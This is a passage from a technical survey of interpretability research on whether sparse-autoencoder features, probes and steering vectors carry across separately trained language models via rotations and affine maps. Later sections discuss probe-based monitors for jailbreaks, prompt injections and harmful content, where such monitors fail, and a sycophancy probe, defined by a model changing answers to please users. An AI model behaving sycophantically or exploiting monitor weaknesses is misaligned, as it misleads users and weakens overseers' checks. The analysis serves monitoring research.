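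The sparsity penalty itself encourages such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but a larger SAE may learn nine, one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, representing a blue square with separate features gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" feature can represent the same vector with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty can therefore select a basis that differs from the model's own variables, and SAEs trained with different seeds may all learn that basis.

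Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the hidden states rather than a universal list of features. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

Song and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average matched cosine of 0.80. Consistency rose with how often a feature was active, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. A language model also rated how similar the descriptions of matched features were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the pairs with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7.

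The two sides' numbers conflict less than their conclusions do. An average cosine of 0.80 is compatible with a large minority of features not reappearing under another seed, and Paulo and Belrose's 42% comes from a larger dictionary, another part of the model and a stricter matching rule. Song and colleagues make a good case that researchers should measure and improve consistency. But consistency can only support the claim that a dictionary is unique, and Leask and colleagues' objections about completeness and combined features would apply even if every seed produced the same dictionary.

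Stability across seeds is still evidence that a feature reflects something the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Finding a feature again under new seeds is therefore stronger evidence than having a convincing description of it.

A feature may be real even if it doesn't reappear when the SAE is trained with a different random seed. Song and colleagues used an SAE with 160 features to represent 80 known directions. The learned features matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because there were several good candidates for the same direction and each run could end up with a different one.

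A feature that is stable across seeds still may not be one of the model's own units. The autoencoders are all trained on the same hidden states with the same objective, so they can all have the same bias towards features that combine simpler ones. Someone who claims that GPT-2 computes with a particular feature also needs to intervene on the model and rule out alternatives, such as a pair of simpler features.

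## Carrying probes and features from one model to another

The autoencoders compared so far take the same hidden states as input. Two separately trained models have different hidden states, and the third axis of one residual stream has no relation to the third axis of the other. A claim such as "sentiment lies along this 768-number vector" therefore has no meaning in the second model. A researcher could try to extend the claim by fitting a map between the two spaces and arguing that the mapped vector plays the same role in the second model.

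### Fitting a rotation or an affine map

As before, let the rows of X and Y hold the two models' centred hidden states for the same n inputs. The Procrustes fit is the rotation R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

Only the last term depends on R. A singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(S·VᵀRᵀU). The product VᵀRᵀU is itself a rotation, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix. That gives

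R = UVᵀ

A direction v in one model, written as a row vector, becomes vR in the other, where R is the matrix that maps the first model's space to the second's. If the models differ in width, R can be a rectangular matrix with orthonormal rows, as in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026). Such a matrix places the smaller space inside the larger one without changing lengths or angles.

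The main alternative to a rotation is an affine map, y ≈ xP + b, which can also stretch and shear. On centred data, the least-squares solution is P = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. For two models with 512-dimensional states, the affine map has 262,656 free parameters and the rotation has 130,816.

With so many free parameters, a map can fit well even when the data are unrelated. Given 513 inputs or fewer, an affine map from 512 dimensions can usually fit any targets perfectly, including random ones. Rotations are more constrained but can also overfit. If X and Y are independent random matrices with 100 rows and 512 columns, the best rotation R still gives a cosine of about 0.95 between XR and Y, each flattened into a vector. The same small-sample bias raises CKA for unrelated networks. With 65,536 rows, the cosine falls to about 0.08. Researchers should therefore test the map on inputs not used to fit it.

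A fit between two models needs a random baseline even when it is tested on held-out inputs. If the rows of Y are shuffled so that their inputs no longer match those of X, the entry of XᵀY that links component i of one model to component j of the other has a typical size of √(nλᵢμⱼ), where λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances of the two components. This is largest for the top components, so even a fit to mismatched inputs tends to pair the two models' highest-variance directions. Such a fit may pass any test that depends only on those directions being aligned.

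### One rotation between Pythia models

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. McCann trained SAEs with 4,096 features at seven points in each model's residual stream. The SAE from the first model then had to reconstruct the hidden states of the other eight, with and without a Procrustes rotation. The score is the explained variance,

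1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

with both squared lengths summed over tokens. Like R², it is negative when the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the mean state h̄. McCann also measured how strongly each feature's activity on one model correlated with its activity on the other over the same tokens. The table gives the range over the seven points.

| | Without rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
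| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Mean correlation of feature activity | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

The failures without a rotation are unsurprising, since rotating a model's own residual stream would make its SAE fail in the same way.

The recovery to 0.85–0.99 is more interesting, but a high explained variance is easy to reach. McCann ran the same experiment on a toy transformer that checks brackets, where the rotated states scored 0.976 to 0.990. Random Gaussian noise with matched mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98 on the same SAEs. The noise contains no features, so matching the covariance is enough to get most of that score, and a rotation can do this by aligning the directions of largest variance. McCann reports the noise baseline only for the toy model.

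A few huge activations can also inflate explained variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), standard GPT-2 SAEs left 0.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 15% of what the paper calls content variance. These figures are consistent if content variance is about 5% of the total.

Feature activity is a harder test, and the results are much weaker. If two models differed only by a rotation, every correlation would be 1 after the fit. In Pythia, the best average correlation at any point is 0.44, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variance in a feature's activity. These correlations suggest that a large part of the difference between seeds remains after the rotation, although McCann concludes that the rotation accounts for most of it.

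McCann searched for the rotation and reordering that would best align the weights of two toy models, then removed components from each, one at a time. The effects of these removals correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between the models. The two networks behave almost identically, but their components contribute differently to that behavior, so the networks are not rotated copies of each other.

McCann trained and evaluated the SAEs on the same 65,536 tokens and doesn't report testing the rotation on other tokens. With so many tokens, overfitting is probably a smaller problem than the covariance, although neighbouring tokens are not independent. Fitting the rotation to shuffled tokens would show how much of the recovery depends on matching the inputs.

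McCann also describes the best map between seeds as "not merely affine but orthogonal". The Procrustes formula can only return orthogonal matrices, so R being orthogonal isn't evidence for this. Comparing R with an affine map on held-out tokens would test the claim.

### Testing for a random rotation

McCann claims that R follows the Haar distribution, in which every rotation is equally likely. The first piece of evidence is that the distance between R and the identity matrix averaged 31.99 on Pythia, close to the √(2 · 512), or 32.00, predicted for a random rotation.

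The match looks impressive until one expands the square:

‖R − I‖² = tr(RᵀR) + tr(I) − 2 tr R = 2d − 2 tr R

A distance near √(2d) therefore implies only that the trace, the sum of R's diagonal entries, is near zero. For example, a matrix that swaps axis 1 with axis 2, axis 3 with axis 4 and so on is not random, but its diagonal entries are all zero, so its distance is exactly 32.

The second piece of evidence is the eigenvalues. A rotation's eigenvalues lie on the unit circle, and McCann found their angles indistinguishable from those of Haar rotations (p ≈ 1.000). But a matrix that moves every axis to the next one and the last axis to the first would also pass this test, because its 512 eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle. McCann rules out plain reorderings of the axes by showing that R is far from the nearest one. However, the same cyclic shift written in another fixed basis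 has the same eigenvalues and need not be close to any reordering. All eight pairs of models could even share that one matrix. Eigenvalues don't determine eigenvectors, and a Haar distribution is largely a claim about eigenvectors.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, and its p-value assumes independent draws. The measured gap was 0.0027, which is suspiciously small because independent samples of the size McCann used would typically differ by about 0.013. The eigenvalues of a single rotation repel one another, which spaces them more evenly than independent draws, so the test overstates the agreement.

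Parts of R may also look random because the data barely constrain them. If the hidden states vary noticeably in only 100 of the 512 directions, noise largely determines where R maps the other 412.

The distance is more informative when it is clearly below √(2d). McCann compared layer 3 of one Pythia model early in training and at the end, and found a distance of 16.81. That implies a trace of about 371, so the average cosine between an axis and its rotated version was 0.72. The rotation raised the SAE's explained variance on the other checkpoint from −0.86 to 0.73, compared with 0.907 on its own checkpoint. This result comes from a single pair of checkpoints, and McCann calls it the most doubtful part of the work.

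### Decoder directions that match too well

Another of McCann's results conflicts with the random rotation. Before any rotation, the decoder directions of SAEs from different Pythia models matched with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at the intermediate layers. McCann treats this as reproducing a familiar finding and argues that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

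But decoder directions live in the same space as the hidden states. If a random rotation separates the two models, it should separate their decoders as well. The best of N random directions in d dimensions has a cosine of at most about

√(2 ln N / d)

with a given direction, which is 0.18 for 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. The reported values are five times as high. They are also suspicious next to the results of Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained from different seeds on one and the same model often share fewer than half their features. Two different models should not agree better than one model agrees with itself.

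A shared starting dictionary, the artefact that affected archetypal SAEs, would explain both the high cosines and the failed reconstructions. The decoders would match because of their shared start, even if the models represented different things. Suppose every SAE starts from the same random directions, and training adds to each direction an unrelated perpendicular change of relative length t. The cosine between two trained versions of a direction is then 1/(1 + t²), so a cosine of 0.92 corresponds to t = 0.29, a turn of about 16° in each run. With only 65,536 training tokens, rarely active features might not move much further than that.

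McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialised, so this remains a hypothesis. It would be easy to test by retraining the SAEs with a different starting seed for each. Li did this in the study of feature removal, where each SAE's seed also set its token order. If the cosines dropped to about 0.18, the rotation could still be random, but the decoder result would not hold. If they stayed at 0.9, the rotation could not be random.

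### Steering without the rotation

McCann claims in the abstract that the fitted rotation transfers both SAEs and steering vectors, but the experiments don't test this for steering vectors. McCann built difference-of-means vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers on the first Pythia model, and added them to the others without rotating them. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, an online post about the work, McCann lists predictions that could prove the account wrong if they fail, including that rotated vectors will steer better.

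McCann's word "inverted" for the Pythia results is also misleading. The post explains it as steering in the opposite direction, but on Pythia McCann measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered outputs, which is never negative and only records how much the output changed. "Inverted" there means that a vector changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as its own model's. It could have done so without making the text any more or less positive.

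A random rotation between the two models wouldn't reliably reverse the sentiment vector's effect. It would turn the vector into an arbitrary direction in the second model, with a cosine of about 0 ± 0.04 to that model's own sentiment vector. Adding such a vector would shift sentiment very slightly, and in the wrong direction about half the time. A large change in the output is more likely to come from general disruption caused by moving the hidden states somewhere they don't normally go.

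Unlike McCann's study, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* fits the rotation on the vectors for some concepts and then steers the second model with rotated vectors for other concepts, whose word stems don't appear in the fitting set. If a rotated vector for a new concept moves the output towards that concept, the rotation has preserved something that the second model responds to.

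### Affine maps between model sizes

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty that pushed each map to undo the other.

They need two maps because of the separate rules for directions and probe weights. An SAE decoder writes directions, so they multiply it by the upward map. An encoder reads hidden states, so the larger model's states have to come down to the smaller model first:

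W_dec′ = W_dec P_up and W_enc′ = P_down W_enc

Hidden states are written as rows here, so the matrices multiply them from the right. One map and its inverse would be enough between models of equal width, but a map between different widths has no exact inverse.

To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran text through one model up to a middle or later layer, mapped the hidden states into the other model, and ran the rest of that model's layers. The table shows the resulting next-word prediction loss (lower is better).

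| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The combined models work, but none performs better than the smaller model alone. Chen and colleagues also mapped the smaller model's states into the larger model's space and back, then finished the computation in the original smaller model. This raised its loss by less than 1%, but the result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the larger space has room for everything in the smaller one. A map that didn't reflect how the larger model uses its space could therefore pass this test too.

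Transferred SAEs performed much better than random but still poorly. Those transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left 21 to 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because a dictionary from the smaller model can span only as many dimensions as that model has. They were still useful as a starting point for training. An SAE for Pythia-160M initialized from a transferred one reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

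Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to mapped states from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160M directly. Steering vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language transferred almost completely for some languages and hardly at all for others. Vectors for other kinds of instruction transferred less well.

Individual features transferred just as unevenly. Structural features, such as one active on the last comma of a list, mostly transferred fairly well. Semantic features, such as one for food, tended to transfer either very well or badly. A GPT-2 small feature that suppresses an attention head also suppressed one in GPT-2 medium after the transfer, but it increased the activity of another attention pattern too. Chen and colleagues call this somewhat mysterious. The result shows that a transferred feature can keep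 its old role and gain a second one.

### Why a closer fit can transfer worse

Chen and colleagues studied transfer only within model families that share a tokenizer and training data. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) compared all 30 ordered pairs of six models, which came from four families and had 4 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted Procrustes rotations on 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, then used the rotations to carry probes for other tasks from one model to another.

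The table covers the first 12 pairs. Each cell gives the AUROC of a probe trained on the target model, followed by the AUROC of a probe carried over from another model. The last column gives the cosine between the carried-over and native difference-of-means directions, corrected for sampling noise and for the part of the direction that 600 sentences cannot recover.

| Task | Discriminant | Difference of means | Corrected cosine |
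|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.965, 0.940 | 0.980, 0.978 | 0.63 |
| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.916, 0.866 | 0.976, 0.970 | 0.51 |
| True statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.853, 0.602 | 0.873, 0.824 | 0.37 |
| Hard maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.736, 0.608 | 0.787, 0.776 | 0.21 |

The difference of means transfers between models much better than the discriminant. This fits the earlier results on sampling noise, because the discriminant puts more weight on directions where the hidden states vary little. Alpman and Altun found that those directions also align less well between models.

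The last column matters more for absolute claims. On the maths problems, the carried probe kept about 95% of the native probe's advantage over chance, but the raw cosine between the two was only 0.13. The correction raises the cosine only to 0.21, so noise isn't the main reason it is low. The carried probe therefore works in the new model even though its direction differs from the one a researcher would find there.

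Alpman and Altun then tried more flexible maps, including ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and small neural networks. All of them predicted the second model's states on the fitting sentences better than the rotation did, but the probes they carried over performed worse. Switching from the rotation to ridge regression raised the average cosine between predicted and actual states from 0.60 to 0.71 but lowered the probes' typical AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85. Raising the number of sentences to 20,000 didn't change how the maps ranked.

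A least-squares map shrinks directions that it predicts unreliably, because doing so reduces its error, and this can change the direction of a probe carried from one model to another. Suppose two directions have the same variance in both models, but the models' states correlate at 0.95 along the first and 0.3 along the second. The map multiplies the first by 0.95 and the second by 0.3, so a probe direction of (1, 1) becomes (0.95, 0.3), whose cosine with the original is 0.89. The best-fitting rotation would leave it at (1, 1). In the real models, ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter of directions seven times as much as the strongest quarter, and about 40% of the maths probe's squared length lay outside the strongest quarter.

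*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found the same trade-off between language models that each learned a single language. The first retrieved item was correct 0.2% of the time with no map and 88.7% of the time with a single rotation. Affine maps and neural networks had lower squared error than the rotation (0.44 and 0.46, against 0.69) but retrieved less accurately. Reconstruction error on hidden states is therefore a poor predictor of how well a map carries a direction.

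Relative representations avoid the need for a map between models. They describe each hidden state by its cosines with the states of a fixed set of sentences, and these numbers mean the same thing in every model. Alpman and Altun compared this method with fitted rotations on several tasks, and neither was better on all of them. One task was detecting prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. On a new collection of injections, relative representations scored 0.43, worse than chance, and 0.61 after centring, while a rotated logistic probe scored 0.85. On the maths problems, relative representations matched or beat the rotated logistic probe.

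Transfer was worst for sycophancy, where the label records whether the target model changes its answer to please the user. Scores fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for a logistic probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for the difference of means. Part of this drop would remain even with a perfect map, because two models often change their answers on different prompts, so a probe that predicted the first model's behaviour perfectly would still make errors on the second's.

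All of these results concern reading hidden states. Alpman and Altun tried writing rotated states back into the target model, but their preliminary experiments failed the preregistered criteria.

### Mapping only what the probes can see

Lee and Kondor argue that a probe can transfer between two models that only partly match. If k probes are the rows of a matrix W, adding any vector n with Wn = 0 to a hidden state leaves every probe's score unchanged. The models therefore have to correspond only on the row space of W, which has at most k dimensions.

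The 11 probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B cover toxicity, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), sentiment and several kinds of harm. Singular value decomposition of W gave the visible directions, and ridge regression on unlabelled texts aligned them with other models. The table gives the AUROC on five concepts, with a randomly initialised network as a control.

| Concept | Qwen-7B itself | Carried to Mistral-7B | Carried to a random network |
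|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The control rules out the regression as the full explanation, since the regression had the same texts and the same flexibility with the random network. Using the carried probes to pick one of eight answers Mistral wrote to each prompt also reduced the share of harmful requests it complied with from 73.8% to 58.4%.

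Restricting the map to visible directions doesn't make these probes more accurate. If Z holds the target's states and X the source's, ridge regression onto the probe scores gives

(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀ(XWᵀ) = [(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀX]Wᵀ

which is the same as mapping the whole state and then applying the probes. Lee and Kondor's measurements agree, with identical scores for the two methods on toxicity and sentiment.

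The restriction matters for concepts outside the set of probes. Lee and Kondor left out privacy violations, whose probe had only 1.4% of its direction within the visible span. On Mistral, the restricted map then scored 0.677 and the full map 0.929. They count the higher score against the full map because it does not show that the concept was missing from the probes. By their definition, 5 of 21 concepts were "silent failures" with all 11 probes, and 8 were with only five probes.

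Every silent failure is a monitor that worked, because the definition requires the full map to reach an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three target models. "Failure" is therefore the wrong word for these cases, which lacked only a justification that someone without target labels could check. Coverage does not guarantee success, since the jailbreak probe was in the set and still fell to 0.669.

The measure of coverage also depends on the coordinates, which is a weakness in a paper about stability under affine maps. An invertible linear map preserves whether a probe lies entirely within the span of the others, but a shear can change a fraction such as 1.4%, because it is calculated from ordinary angles between probe weights. A better measure would be the fraction of the variance in the new probe's scores that the other probes' scores can predict. That fraction is the same in all coordinates,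 and it might explain why privacy violations still transferred at 0.677 instead of 0.5.

### What "the same feature" can mean

In the weakest sense, a feature carries over from one model to another if both models contain the same information, which a researcher can check by training a separate probe in each. In a stronger sense, it carries over if one readout works in both models, using a map between them that was fitted without labels. Readouts for toxicity and sentiment meet the stronger standard between Qwen and Mistral, while readouts for jailbreaks barely meet it.

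Two features can also match by being active on the same texts, but they may still have different directions. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), one feature responded to the same kind of context in dictionaries from three seeds, although the decoder cosines between one version and the other two were only 0.65 and 0.79. If McCann's decoders match because they started from the same point, features can also share a direction without being active on the same texts.

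If a feature in model A is the same as one in model B, and that one is the same as one in model C, then A's feature should be the same as C's. Cosine thresholds don't guarantee this. Two steps with a cosine of 0.7 can add up to 91°, making the first and last directions roughly perpendicular. Alpman and Altun tested chains of three models, using different sentences for each step. The median chain kept 96 to 99.9% of the direct map's advantage over chance, depending on the task, but the worst kept 47%.

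In the strictest sense, transfer means that the map carries one model's direction onto the other's and that the carried vector has the same effect on the output. Few studies have tested this effect on held-out concepts. For several tasks, carried probes have low cosine similarity to probes trained directly on the second model, which is evidence against the first condition.

Even when a rotation does carry v onto the right direction, the result is less absolute than it seems. Rotations preserve dot products, so

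(vR)·(xR) = v·x

for every hidden state x. If xR is close to the second model's state for the same text, then vR scores the texts in the second model much as v scores them in the first. The 768 numbers have changed completely, and what the two models share is how the direction relates to their hidden states. A fitted rotation can therefore rescue an absolute claim only where a relational one already holds.
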